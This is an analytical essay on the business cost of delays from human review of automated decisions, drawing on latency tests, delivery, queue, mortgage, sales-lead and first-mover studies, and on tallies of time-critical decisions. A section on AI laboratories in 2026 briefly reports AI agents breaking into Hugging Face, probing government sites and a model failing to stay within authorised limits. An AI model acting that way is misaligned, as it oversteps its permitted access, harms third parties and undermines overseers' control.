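The most quoted figure on this subject is that every 100 milliseconds of delay costs Amazon 1 per cent of its sales. It comes from Greg Linden, a former Amazon engineer. In a blog post responding to a talk by Google's Marissa Mayer, he wrote that Amazon had tested delays in steps of 100 milliseconds and found "substantial and costly drops in revenue". James Hamilton quotes the post in *The Cost of Latency*. The 1 per cent figure appears in Linden's later slides, *Make Data Useful*, which the marketing-software company Conductor traces to a talk for a Stanford data-mining class. The slides give no sample size, test length or margin of error.

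Michálek (2025), a consultant on website speed, asks his colleagues to stop citing Amazon's figure because nobody outside the company could ever check it and the tests date from around 2006. He prefers a newer result from the delivery company Talabat, where cutting the time before a page became usable from 2.1 seconds to 1 second raised revenue by 0.3 per cent. At Bing's rate, the increase would have been more than 6 per cent. The two tests measured speed differently, but a gap this large shows that one company's figure is a poor basis for predicting another's.

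On the same slide, Linden reports that half a second of delay reduced Google's traffic by 20 per cent, but this figure is probably wrong. It came from Mayer's account of a randomised test in which Google showed 30 search results instead of 10, which also made the page half a second slower. Kohavi and colleagues calculate from Bing's figures that the delay alone would have cost about 3 per cent of revenue, and they suspect that the change in the number of results mattered more. When Bing tested 20 results instead of 10, adding one more advertisement cancelled the loss of revenue, even though it slowed the page slightly.

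### A slow reply and a slow decision

A search user waits at a screen for something that normally arrives at once, while a person who has asked for a refund has usually gone to do something else. Even in search, the effect of a delay depends on which part of the service is late. Bing delayed the panel to the right of its search results by 250 milliseconds, when users already had what they came for, and detected no effect among almost 20 million users. The same delay to the whole page had cost 1.5 per cent of revenue.

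A firm can therefore often reply quickly by machine while a person takes longer over the decision. The online shop can confirm within a second that it has received the claim for the cracked coffee machine and promise an answer by tomorrow. The refund still takes 99 minutes, but the customer doesn't have to sit waiting for it.

Where the review falls in the process matters just as much. Suppose a person at a shop takes ten minutes to check each large order for fraud. If the check happens before the payment page responds, most customers will probably leave. *Need for Speed* finds that shoppers are most sensitive to slowdowns at checkout. If the check happens after the page confirms the order, customers notice the delay only if the parcel arrives later.

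### Parcels that arrive sooner

Fisher, Gallino and Xu studied how delivery time affects sales at a US clothing retailer that had shipped all its online orders from one warehouse in the east. When the retailer opened a second warehouse in the west, customers there began to receive parcels sooner. The researchers used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in sales to these customers with the change in sales to customers whose delivery times stayed the same. This isolates the effect of faster delivery if sales to both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The American Marketing Association's *Is Faster Delivery Worth It for Your Firm's Bottom Line* summarises the results.

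Online sales in the west rose by 3.8 per cent, or 1.45 per cent for each business day cut from an initial delivery time of seven. Sales in the retailer's physical shops also rose, by about 0.6 per cent for each day saved. The gains built up gradually, as the losses did when Google slowed its searches. The retailer did not announce the change, so customers could learn about it only when their parcels arrived sooner. A rival that advertised faster delivery might gain more, but the study does not show how much.

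If an extra day loses as much in sales as a saved day gains, a day's review would cost 1.45 per cent of online sales. At a warehouse that takes orders around the clock and sends out one lorry a day, a ten-minute review would delay only the orders that would otherwise have been ready in the last ten minutes before the lorry left, or one in 144. The average cost would be about 0.01 per cent of sales.

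The profit lost to delay is small beside the reviewer's wage. On a $100 order with a 50 per cent profit margin, a one-day delay would cost about 73 cents in profit, and a ten-minute delay about half a cent. Four minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs $2. Even if the same customer also spent $100 in the retailer's shops, a day's delay would cost only about $1 in profit. A retailer like this one would have a reason to drop review if it caught too few frauds to pay for itself, but the delay would hardly affect that decision.

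### Queues at a deli counter

People waiting in a shop are less patient. Lu, Musalem and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Effect of Queues on Customer Purchases*, studied the deli counter of one Latin American supermarket for about seven months. A camera recorded the queue every half hour, and the researchers matched the pictures to 284,709 shopping trips by 13,103 customers with loyalty cards.

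People who want ham for the weekend all come to the deli at the same time and create the queue themselves, so a simple comparison would suggest that queues increase sales. At 8 p.m. on weekends, when about ten people were waiting, 34 per cent of shoppers bought something from the deli, compared with 28 per cent at 4 p.m. on weekdays, when about two were waiting. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing different visits by the same customer and allowing for the date and time of day. They still describe their data as observational, because a customer may want ham more on one visit than on another.

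After these adjustments, queues of up to about five people made little difference, but an increase from 10 people to 15 cut the share of shoppers who made a purchase from 30 per cent to 27, a loss of a tenth of sales. Customers grew more sensitive as the queue got longer, while shoppers on slow websites grew less sensitive as the delay increased. Neither pattern can safely be applied to the other setting or to a bank's credit department.

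Customers also paid more attention to the length of the line than to how fast it moved. Cutting the queue from 12 people to 6 raised the chance of a purchase by 5 per cent, while doubling the staff from one to two, with an average queue, raised it by only 0.9 per cent, even though both changes halve the wait. The deli study didn't test promised answer times, but they may affect loan applicants, who can't see the other applications, as the visible line affects shoppers. If so, a lender that promises an answer in two days and gives it in one may lose fewer applicants than one that promises an hour and takes three.

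If the counter serves one customer a minute, joining a queue of 15 people instead of 5 adds ten minutes of waiting. The estimates imply that this reduces the share of shoppers who buy from about 31 per cent to 27, a loss of roughly one sale in seven. Most of the loss comes as the queue grows from 10 people to 15. The supermarket's packaged products replaced only about 7 per cent of the deli sales lost when the queue grew from 5 people to 10.

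### Faster mortgages

Mortgages take much longer to arrange than parcels take to deliver, and they are worth far more, so they are a better test of whether slow decisions lose customers. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) compared US lenders that take applications entirely online and automate much of the assessment with other lenders. The online lenders handled applications about 20 per cent faster, after allowing for recorded differences between the loans, and their borrowers were no more likely to default. The online lenders' share of the market rose from 2 per cent in 2010 to 8 per cent in 2016.

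Speed may not explain the six points of market share that the faster lenders gained. They were also more convenient, and in slides on the study, Fuster and colleagues list regulation as another possible cause. Borrowers with simple finances may also prefer to apply online, and their applications may be easier to process in ways the records don't show.

Attributing online lenders' entire gain in market share to speed gives a generous estimate of its effect. If an ordinary application takes 50 days, online lenders are about ten days faster, and each day saved adds 0.6 percentage points of market share. At that rate, a ten-minute human review would reduce market share by about 0.004 points. A full day's delay would reduce it by 0.6 points, which a large lender would notice, but an organised lender could avoid the delay by having someone review the file during the wait for a property valuation.

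However, applicants may care more about the first answer than about the final payment. According to the slides, Rocket Mortgage, an online service, approved some applications in as little as 8 minutes. A ten-minute review would more than double that time but add about 0.01 per cent to a 50-day process. Published estimates of overall processing time can't show how many people give up or apply elsewhere while they wait for the first answer.

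The online lenders also expanded more readily when demand for mortgages jumped, which fits the queue model. Their advantage is therefore probably greatest in busy months, and hiring temporary reviewers could remove some of it. The default figures matter because, if automated assessment is cheaper and no worse at spotting bad borrowers, lenders have a reason to use fewer people even when no applicant is in a hurry.

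### The sales-lead study

The largest claimed penalty for slowness comes from research on sales leads, which are enquiries from potential customers, such as those sent through a company's website. *The Short Life of Online Sales Leads* (Oldroyd, McElheran and Elkington, 2011) examined 1.25 million leads received by 42 US companies, 29 selling to consumers and 13 to other businesses. Firms that tried to contact the person within an hour were "nearly seven times as likely to qualify the lead" as firms that tried an hour later, and more than 60 times as likely as firms that waited 24 hours or longer.

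The study counts a lead as qualified once the company has had a meaningful conversation with a key decision-maker, so the result concerns conversations, not sales. It also compares leads that companies chose to answer quickly with leads they chose to answer slowly, and salespeople call the promising ones first. A large company asking for a quote gets a call within minutes, while an enquiry with an obviously fake name and phone number may wait for days.

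Fast calls can appear more effective than they are if a sales team calls its best leads first. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 leads are good, and that 30 per cent of the good leads and 1 per cent of the others produce a conversation, however long the company waits to call. The team recognises most of the good leads and calls 180 of them within an hour, along with 20 of the others. The early calls succeed 27 per cent of the time and the later ones 1.7 per cent, almost a 16-fold difference, even though speed has no effect.

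Other differences could also make quick replies look more effective than they are. A person who sends an enquiry at 11 in the morning is probably still at a desk at noon, while one who writes at midnight gets a call the next day, perhaps during a meeting. Firms that answer quickly may also have better salespeople. Some of the effect is surely real, because people do lose interest or buy from someone else. A company could measure the real effect by choosing at random which leads to call after one hour and which after two.

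The figures also fit poorly with the usual exponential decay formula. A sevenfold fall in an hour implies a half-life of about 21 minutes, which would leave almost nothing after a day, but the reported fall over a day or more is only about 60-fold. Interest may fade quickly in the first hour and slowly afterward, but the curve would look much the same if good leads were answered early and poor ones late.

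One of the researchers, David Elkington, had a commercial interest in the subject. When he presented earlier research with Oldroyd, he was chief executive of InsideSales.com, which sold software for phoning leads (Elkington and Oldroyd, 2007, *How Much Time Do You Have Before Web-Generated Leads Go Cold*). In *Fast is Only the First Step*, Matthew Bellows of Yesware, another sales-software company, describes going to the InsideSales.com website to find the research. Someone rang him within five minutes to ask whether he was interested in an automatic dialler, and he got off the phone as fast as he could. The company had called quickly without knowing anything about what he wanted.

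The claim has also changed as marketers have repeated it. Digital Applied (2026) rightly warns that the 2007 study used one vendor's data and was not a randomised trial, but it then describes the 2011 article as an analysis of 1.25 million leads across 2,241 companies. That number of companies belongs to a separate audit, in which Oldroyd and colleagues sent test enquiries to US firms and timed their replies:

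| Response | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Within an hour | 37% |
| 1 to 24 hours | 16% |
| After more than 24 hours | 24% |
| Never | 23% |

Among the firms that answered within 30 days, the average response took 42 hours. Nearly half of all the firms took more than a day or never replied, so competition had evidently not forced them to be fast. Perhaps their managers didn't know how much business they were losing, or perhaps they were losing much less than the 60-fold figure suggests. Some firms may have spotted that the test enquiry was not worth pursuing. Possibly none of these delays came from human approval, since the salespeople may not have needed anyone's permission to reply.

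### What ten minutes or a day would cost

The table uses the assumptions above to convert each result into the cost of a human review. It treats the whole review as extra delay, with none of it done alongside other work.

| What waits | Ten-minute review | One-day review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of search results | Nearly all use | Nearly all use | Tests covered two seconds at most |
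| An online order awaiting dispatch | About 0.01% of sales | About 1.45% of sales | One clothing retailer |
| A shopper at a deli counter | About one sale in seven | All sales | One counter, and an assumed speed of service |
| A mortgage application | At most about 0.004 points of market share | At most about 0.6 points | Credits speed with all the online lenders' growth |
| A reply to a sales enquiry | 0 to 28% of useful conversations | 0 to 98% | Salespeople choose whom to call first |

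Estimates of how much speed matters for sales enquiries range from no effect to the published ratios taken at face value, which is too wide a range to guide a decision about review. The order and mortgage figures are more useful, and they suggest that a ten-minute delay matters little where customers already expect to wait for days. A day's delay matters more, but a firm can shorten it by employing more reviewers.

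The people in the search and deli rows wait on the spot for an answer. Customers of an AI customer-service agent would be in much the same position if a reviewer had to approve each answer. A customer asking by live chat why a bill has gone up might wait a minute, but would probably be gone after ten. If the agent answers the question immediately and a person reviews only a proposed $300 credit, only the credit is delayed.

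Companies that use AI agents for credit or customer service could measure this cost directly. Guda and colleagues describe a consumer lender that sped up its identity checks with AI agents, but faster checks alone don't show that it won more customers. The lender could hold one random sample of approved offers for ten minutes and another for a day, then count how many applicants in each group still accepted. If half of applicants normally accept, it would need about 400 in each group to reliably detect a fall of ten percentage points, and about 40,000 to detect a fall of one point. Nobody would review the held offers, so the test would measure the effect of the delay separately from whatever a reviewer might catch or get wrong.

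## Comparisons of early movers and fast deciders across firms

Slowing a website or a parcel shows what a delay costs on each sale, but not whether a firm that acts before its rivals gains a position they can't later take back. Business writers call that lasting gain first-mover advantage. If it is large, a firm could lose a whole market, instead of a few orders, because of one slow approval. Some scholars have looked for it by comparing firms that entered markets early with those that entered late. Others have compared firms that make big decisions quickly with firms that make them slowly.

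### Why entering first can help or hurt

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery wrote the review that still organises the subject, *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). They identified three ways in which an early start can pay, and in 1998 they added a fourth, network effects:

- The first firm can build up experience or patents that keep its technology ahead.
- It can take scarce things before anyone else does, such as the best sites or a place in customers' memories.
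- Its customers may find it costly to leave, because they have trained their staff on the product or bought software to match.
- The product may become more useful as more people use it, as a messaging service does.

Followers have advantages too. They can wait until it is clear what customers want, and they can copy. In early studies, the economist Edwin Mansfield estimated that duplicating a patented innovation cost about 65 per cent of what the pioneer spent. Pioneers also get stuck with old equipment or hesitate to undercut their own products. Docutel, which made early cash machines, lost its market when banks wanted systems that could transfer funds electronically. Lieberman and Montgomery give these examples in a 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, and advise readers to be suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming its mechanism.

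The mechanism also determines how much a short delay matters. Experience, customer habits and a base of users all grow with the length of the lead, so a firm that enters three days late loses three days' growth out of perhaps several years. When firms compete for something scarce, a short delay can lose all of it, much as in the races between trading machines. If two chains want the same corner site, for example, a chain that is ready to sign a day after its rival loses the site.

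### The pioneers that disappeared

Until the early 1990s most of the evidence favoured pioneers. Much of it came from PIMS, a database in which companies described their own business units. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of about 29 per cent. But PIMS contained only surviving businesses, and 52 per cent of them classified themselves as pioneers.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied 36 kinds of product using magazines and books written while each market was forming. They identified the first firm to sell each product, whether or not that firm had survived, and the "early leader", the firm with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

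| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Current market leader | 11% | 53% |

Many brands known as pioneers entered their markets after other brands. For example, Trommer's Red Letter, a light beer, went on sale 14 years before Miller Lite. On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, but the gap was five years in markets that began after the Second World War. In those newer markets, the typical pioneer led for only five years.

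Including pioneers that no longer exist explains about half of the gap between this 10 per cent and the earlier figures of around 30. Golder and Tellis think the rest probably comes from identifying the true pioneer. Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of those identifications. For example, they regard Xerox as the pioneer of plain-paper copying, whereas Golder and Tellis treat it as a late entrant to copying machines in general.

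The table is also weaker evidence for waiting than it looks. Golder and Tellis counted the pioneers that failed, but they selected the early leaders because they were already succeeding, so followers that entered 13 years late and went bankrupt appear in neither column. The figures are good evidence that being first guarantees little, but they can't show that a typical firm would do better by entering later.

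### Share, profit and skill

In *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (1997), Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon examined how research methods affected the results of 66 tests of first-mover advantage, 54 of which supported it. Tests were much more likely to find an advantage if they measured market share rather than profit or survival, ignored how strong the entrants were, or covered industries that the researchers had picked individually. Tests with none of these features found an advantage no more often than would be expected by chance.

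They found little sign that leaving out failed firms affected the results, which seems to contradict Golder and Tellis. Both findings can be true. Including failed pioneers may halve the average pioneer's market share and still leave it above the average follower's. In that case, a test only for whether an advantage exists would give the same answer with or without them.

In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003), William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers earned higher profits than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that, because their costs were higher. Patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about rival products helped pioneers stay ahead. A firm that discounts the future heavily might accept lower profits later in exchange for the early gains.

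Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, argue that early entry is most advantageous when both the market and its technology change slowly. Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, tested this on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries from 1998 to 2008. The first operators' profit margin before interest, tax and depreciation was 33 percentage points higher than their followers' in 1999 and 11 points higher in 2008. The arrival of 3G networks reduced the first operators' lead in both profit and market share, while fast market growth reduced only their lead in share.

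UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes these advantages as disappearing when 3G arrived, but an 11-point lead is still large. Some of the narrowing may also be unrelated to 3G, since a follower that had just built its network in 1999 would have improved its margin anyway.

Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002), in *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, found that pioneers do better where customers want variety and worse where customers mainly want quality. They also found that pioneers fail more often where later technology is much better than theirs.

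The hardest problem is that strong firms may choose to enter early. Franco and colleagues (2009) found that technologically weak pioneers survived poorly compared with firms that followed or stayed out, so an average over all pioneers mixes the effects of timing and skill. *Three Essays on Entry Timing*, a doctoral dissertation, avoids this problem by studying cannabis shops in Washington State, where a lottery set the order in which retailers entered each local area. Pioneers were more likely to have an advantage where rivalry was more intense. The result concerns one unusual trade, with legal limits on who could sell, but the random order makes it better evidence about timing than most studies of large companies.

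### Firms that decide quickly

Early research on the speed of strategic decisions, such as whether to launch a product or buy a competitor, used very small samples. For *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Kathleen Eisenhardt (1989) interviewed the top managers of eight microcomputer companies. The fast companies took roughly two to four months to make a major decision, while the slow ones often took a year or more. The fast companies also performed better.

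More surprisingly, the quick managers used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives. They followed current operating figures closely, compared options side by side and relied on one or two experienced advisers. When the team couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager responsible made the choice. They saved time by doing several things at once and having a rule for ending arguments, not by removing human scrutiny.

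In *Antecedents and Outcomes of Decision Speed in Different Environmental Contexts* (1991), William Judge and Alex Miller studied 32 organisations in biotechnology, textiles and hospitals. Faster decisions were associated with better performance only in biotechnology, the fastest-changing of the three fields. This fits the idea that delay matters mainly in fast-changing environments, but the small sample makes the evidence weak. With about 11 organisations in each industry, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study would probably have missed a moderate benefit of speed in hospitals or textiles.

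Robert Baum and Stefan Wally (2003), in *Strategic Decision Speed and Firm Performance*, studied a much larger sample of 318 chief executives and found that firms whose executives decided faster later grew more and earned higher profits. In a sample of that size, a correlation of just 0.11 would pass the usual test of significance, although speed would then account for little more than 1 per cent of the differences in performance. A significant link is therefore little evidence of how much a firm would gain by speeding up.

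Baum and Wally measured performance after speed, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which this year's profits explain last year's quick decisions. But a company with plenty of cash, good records and experienced managers can decide quickly and also tends to do well, whether or not the speed helps. Combining many studies doesn't remove this problem. Cankurtaran, Langerak and Griffin (2013), in their meta-analysis *Consequences of New Product Development Speed*, found that products developed faster were on average more successful, but firms may also develop a product faster because they understand it well.

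These studies also cover decisions that people made from start to finish. None compares firms that wait for a person to approve a machine's proposal with firms that don't. A three-day review would add about 3 per cent to a three-month decision, a small delay compared with the difference of months between Eisenhardt's fast and slow firms.

### When a few days change who is first

Review delay changes the order of entry only if the next firm is close behind, as when two lenders compete for the same applicant. If the gap between the first firm and the next varies randomly with an average of *m* days, under the same assumption as in the queue model, the chance that the leader loses its place because of a delay of *d* days is 1 − *e*^(−*d*/*m*).

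| Average gap to the next firm | Three-day delay | Thirty-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 33 years | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 3.4 years | 0.2% | 2% |
| 6 months | 2% | 15% |
| 3 weeks | 13% | 76% |
| 2 days | 78% | Nearly 100% |

The top two rows use averages that Lieberman and Montgomery report from a study of 46 major innovations. Rivals took nearly 33 years on average to appear for products introduced at the start of the twentieth century, and 3.4 years for those introduced between 1967 and 1986. The gap has probably shortened since.

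If a firm develops a product with AI agents, and work stops for half a day while people review each of 60 proposals from the agents, the reviews add 30 days to the project. Reviews that people do while other work continues add much less.

The loss from delay also depends on how much market share a firm gains by entering first. Among US money market funds, the first to enter a category had an average share of 29.2 per cent and the second 19.2 per cent. If order of entry caused the whole 10-point difference, a three-day delay would lose a firm an average of 0.02 points when the gap between the two entries was 3.4 years, and 1.3 points when it was three weeks. Some of the first funds probably had better managers, so these estimates overstate the loss.

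Existing studies could hardly detect the effect of a few days' delay. Gomez and colleagues treated the first two operators as joint pioneers if they entered within six months of each other. Lieberman abandoned a study of internet companies partly because he couldn't decide how to treat a firm that entered two days after another. Counting such firms as tied is reasonable when studying decades of competition, but it removes the cases in which a few days of review might have mattered.

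Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, but the order of filing didn't decide who would dominate the market. Golder and Tellis note that Bell's company dominated only after a patent settlement with Western Union that cost it 20 per cent of its revenue for 17 years.

### AI laboratories in 2026

Companies that build the most advanced AI models are a current example of rivals only weeks apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. OpenAI made all four models, but these scores are too far apart in time to show how often a rival took the lead in between or how long each lead lasted.

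A different index gives an example of a short lead. On 7 September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 joint first. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 19 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, and by the end of the month Opus 5.5 was ahead of both. One change of leader can't establish an average, but this one puts the firms near the three-week row of the table.

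In the same months, several laboratories chose to wait. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The delays that followed were much longer than any approval of a single action:

- OpenAI stopped part of the trial-and-error training that prepares models for release for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).
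- Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).
- By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.
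- OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Epoch AI puts recent progress at about 14 points a year on its index. Even if a two-week pause had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, it would have set the company back about half a point. Epoch's score for one model, o1, differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its table, so a loss of that size would be hard to detect.

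No commercial loss is visible so far either. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. The later figure is uncertain and the two may not measure quite the same thing, but neither report gives evidence that customers left because OpenAI had paused.

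That is weak evidence that waiting did OpenAI no harm. September's revenue came from models that OpenAI had trained before the pauses, and Astra's release may have hidden a loss if revenue might have grown faster without the delays. Anthropic paused too, and in a race only the gap between rivals matters. The broadest pause and the shelved release were at most a few weeks old by early October, whereas Boulding and Christen needed more than a decade of profit data to see the pioneers' advantage reverse.

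It is unclear whether OpenAI's pauses helped Anthropic reach the top of the Artificial Analysis index. The late-September pause can't have caused this, because Anthropic had already launched its model. The August pause might have contributed, but a new model from a strong rival could have taken the lead anyway.

When leads are short, a few days of delay are more likely to change which laboratory is ahead, but being ahead is also worth less. If a rival releases a better model within three weeks, customers have little time to become attached to the leader's. Suarez and Lanzolla would expect early entry to bring the least advantage when technology changes this fast.

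AI laboratories could be an exception if each lead helps a laboratory win the next one. Samsung's leads in memory chips worked this way. It entered each new generation early, earned high profits before rivals arrived, and spent them on leading the following generation. An AI laboratory whose best model speeds up its own research might do the same, and a delay that lost it one lead could then lose it several. Two months of revenue reports and test scores can't show whether this is happening.

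## Counting the consequential decisions that cannot wait

A race between trading machines lasts millionths of a second, while a company can take months to decide on a product launch. The cost of human review to a whole economy depends partly on what share of important decisions are too fast for a person to review. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of that share.

The closest figure comes from firefighting, where, according to Fire Engineering's *Fireground Command Decisions*, the psychologist Gary Klein wrote that commanders make 80 per cent of their decisions in less than a minute. His original research, published with Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco as *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, has a similar figure for how commanders decided rather than how quickly. The study examined 156 decision points from unusual incidents. In over 80 per cent of them, the commander recognised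 a typical situation and knew from experience what to do, without considering a second option. Klein and colleagues found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent.

Neither figure gives the share of decisions that cannot wait for review, even in firefighting, because a commander who decides in 40 seconds may have had five minutes to decide. The research does suggest that an experienced reviewer could judge a familiar case quickly.

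Businesses tend to sort decisions by criteria other than urgency. S&P Global (2026) found that 46 per cent of organisations use AI to improve their decisions and that 43 per cent plan to start within a year. It expects automation to grow fastest for repetitive, simple, low-risk decisions, and would keep human judgement for anything that affects a person's rights, livelihood or health. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions to learn how much autonomy people give AI agents and how risky the agents' actions are. Risk is a poor guide to urgency, since a risky action may be able to wait a week while a harmless one has to happen now.

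### Three meanings of "consequential"

The answer depends on which decisions count as consequential, and there are at least three reasonable ways to choose:

- **By number.** Every decision that affects someone else's money, rights, health or safety counts once. Refusing a $4 coffee counts as much as refusing a mortgage.
- **By money.** Each decision counts in proportion to the sum that changes hands.
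- **By serious harm.** Only decisions that could, if wrong, kill or badly injure someone, or cost them their liberty, home or livelihood, count at all.

Decisions of the same type can also allow very different amounts of time. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) uses the Space Shuttle's engines as an example. A pressure warning may leave minutes to act if a fuel line is leaking and hours if a sensor is faulty. The count below therefore gives the share of each type of decision that is latency-bound, instead of classifying the whole type as latency-bound or not.

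### Card payments and advertisements

Most people never think of the two most numerous types as decisions. When a shopper taps a card, the shop's terminal sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software checks the balance and fraud risk and replies within a second or two. No employee sees the request, and a careful review would take far too long for a shopper at the till. Online orders can be checked before the parcel leaves, so up to 30 per cent of card payments might be reviewable.

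Software sells much online advertising in a similar way, through real-time bidding. When someone opens a web page, the site's software offers the ad space on an exchange. The exchange sends details about the visitor to companies that buy space for advertisers, their software bids, and the winner's ad appears. Behr explains in *Advertising Tracking Shares User Data 178 Trillion Times Per Year* that the whole auction takes place while the page loads.

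ICCL's *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022) counts 294 billion broadcasts of visitors' data a day in the United States and 197 billion in Europe, or about 178 trillion a year in total. ICCL is an Irish civil liberties group that campaigns against real-time bidding, the practice behind these broadcasts. *What is Real Time Bidding?* (Geoghegan, 2025) gives the same annual figure for auctions, but one auction may involve several broadcasts, so there could be far fewer auctions.

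### Fifteen kinds of decision

The table gives new and very rough estimates for one year in the United States, including US forces abroad. Only the advertising volume comes from a published count. The advertising dollar figure assumes that the US share of the industry's revenue equals its share of broadcasts. The windows for trading, air defence and cyber attacks are based on the timings in those fields. All the other figures are round assumptions, which could easily be wrong by a factor of three, or of ten for the grid and military rows.

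| Decision | Window | Time to review | Latency-bound share | Number a year | Money a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online ad auction | 1 second | 30 seconds | 100% | 107 trillion | $70 billion |
| Card authorisation | 10 seconds | 4 minutes | 100% (70–100%) | 150 billion | $10 trillion |
| Share trade | Microseconds to days | 1 minute | 20% (10–44%) | 20 billion | $150 trillion |
| Grid protection | 0.1 seconds | 1 minute | 100% | 1 million | $10 billion |
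| Air defence | 7 seconds to 10 minutes | 1 minute | 80% (50–100%) | 1,000 | $1 billion |
| Intrusion containment | 29 minutes on average | 5 minutes | 16% (16–100%) | 200,000 | $20 billion |
| Emergency triage | Minutes to hours | 2 minutes | 0.3% (0–1%) | 150 million | Under treatment |
| Medical treatment | Minutes to weeks | 10 minutes | 0.05% (0–0.3%) | 1 billion | $4 trillion |
| Credit | 1 day | 20 minutes | 0% | 200 million | $4 trillion |
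| Hiring | 1 week | 30 minutes | 0% | 65 million | $3 trillion |
| Benefit claim | 1 month | 1 hour | 0% | 50 million | $500 billion |
| Court ruling | 3 months | 1 day | 0% | 30 million | $500 billion |
| Merger | 3 months | 1 week | 0% | 10,000 | $2 trillion |
| Law-making | 6 months | 1 week | 0% | 20,000 | $8 trillion |
| Strike on a planned target | 1 day | 2 hours | 0% | 1,000 | $1 billion |

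Some of the entries need explaining:

- **Share trades.** The 20 per cent is roughly the share of trading value that took place in races in London, and the range covers the narrowest and widest definitions of a race.
- **Grid protection.** A device called a relay detects a fault on a power line and cuts the current in about a tenth of a second, before the line burns or the fault spreads.
- **Intrusions.** At an average of 29 minutes, about 16 per cent of intruders would spread during a five-minute review. The upper figure of 100 per cent applies to a team that treats every early alert as latency-bound.
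- **Triage and treatment.** About one emergency patient in a hundred needs life-saving care at once. A nurse can often see this at a glance, so the estimate treats only a third of these cases as latency-bound. It adds half a million urgent treatment decisions, such as those during an operation.

The estimate assumes that serious harm is at stake in none of the advertising, card and trading decisions, all of the air-defence and strike decisions, and one in ten decisions of every other type. That gives about 150 million such decisions a year, two-thirds of them about medical treatment.

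| Definition of "consequential" | Latency-bound share | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 99.98% | 95–99.99% |
| Money that changes hands | 22% | 12–42% |
| Serious harm | 0.7% | 0.1–3% |

A reader could correctly use this table to argue either that nearly all decisions are too fast for people or that hardly any are.

### How one category decides the answer

Removing the busiest categories one at a time changes the count completely:

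| Decisions included | Latency-bound share by number |
|---|---|
| All fifteen types | 99.98% |
| Without ad auctions | 90% |
| Without ad auctions or card payments | 19% |
| Without ad auctions, card payments or share trades | 0.14% |

Better data on advertising would hardly help, because even if each auction involved 100 broadcasts, the US would hold about a trillion auctions a year and the top row would still exceed 98 per cent. The list also omits the small decisions that people make at work. If 160 million workers each made ten decisions a day that mattered to someone else, they would make about 370 billion a year, and the second row would fall from 90 per cent to 29. The percentage by number therefore means very little, since the count depends mainly on how finely someone divides activity into separate decisions.

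Share trading accounts for 82 per cent of the total by money. Without it, 31 per cent of the money is latency-bound, nearly all of it in card payments. Without card payments as well, the figure is 0.4 per cent. These totals also count some dollars twice, for example when a patient pays a hospital bill by card.

The amount of money a fast decision moves overstates what it puts at risk. The seller of a $7,500 block of shares still gets about $7,500 after losing a race, since the average race in London cost the loser a tiny fraction of the price. To count only the money that bad decisions lose, suppose that fraud takes 0.1 per cent of card payments, that a tenth of advertising money is wasted and that traders lose 0.42 basis points, the London figure for races. Fast decisions then lose about $23 billion a year. If bad decisions in the slow rows waste 5 per cent of the money involved, they lose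 about $1.1 trillion, and fast decisions account for only 2 per cent of all losses. If they waste 1 per cent, the share from fast decisions rises to about 10 per cent.

The harm measure depends on a different omission, the braking that drivers do to avoid crashes, which no passenger could approve in time. If each American driver had roughly one such moment a year, there would be perhaps 200 million more latency-bound decisions, and their share by serious harm would rise from 0.7 to 57 per cent. People make most of these decisions themselves, without a machine's proposal to review, but automatic braking already makes some of them and self-driving cars make all of their own. Fast physical control could therefore outweigh every other kind of serious decision, even though nobody sensible proposes requiring human approval for braking.

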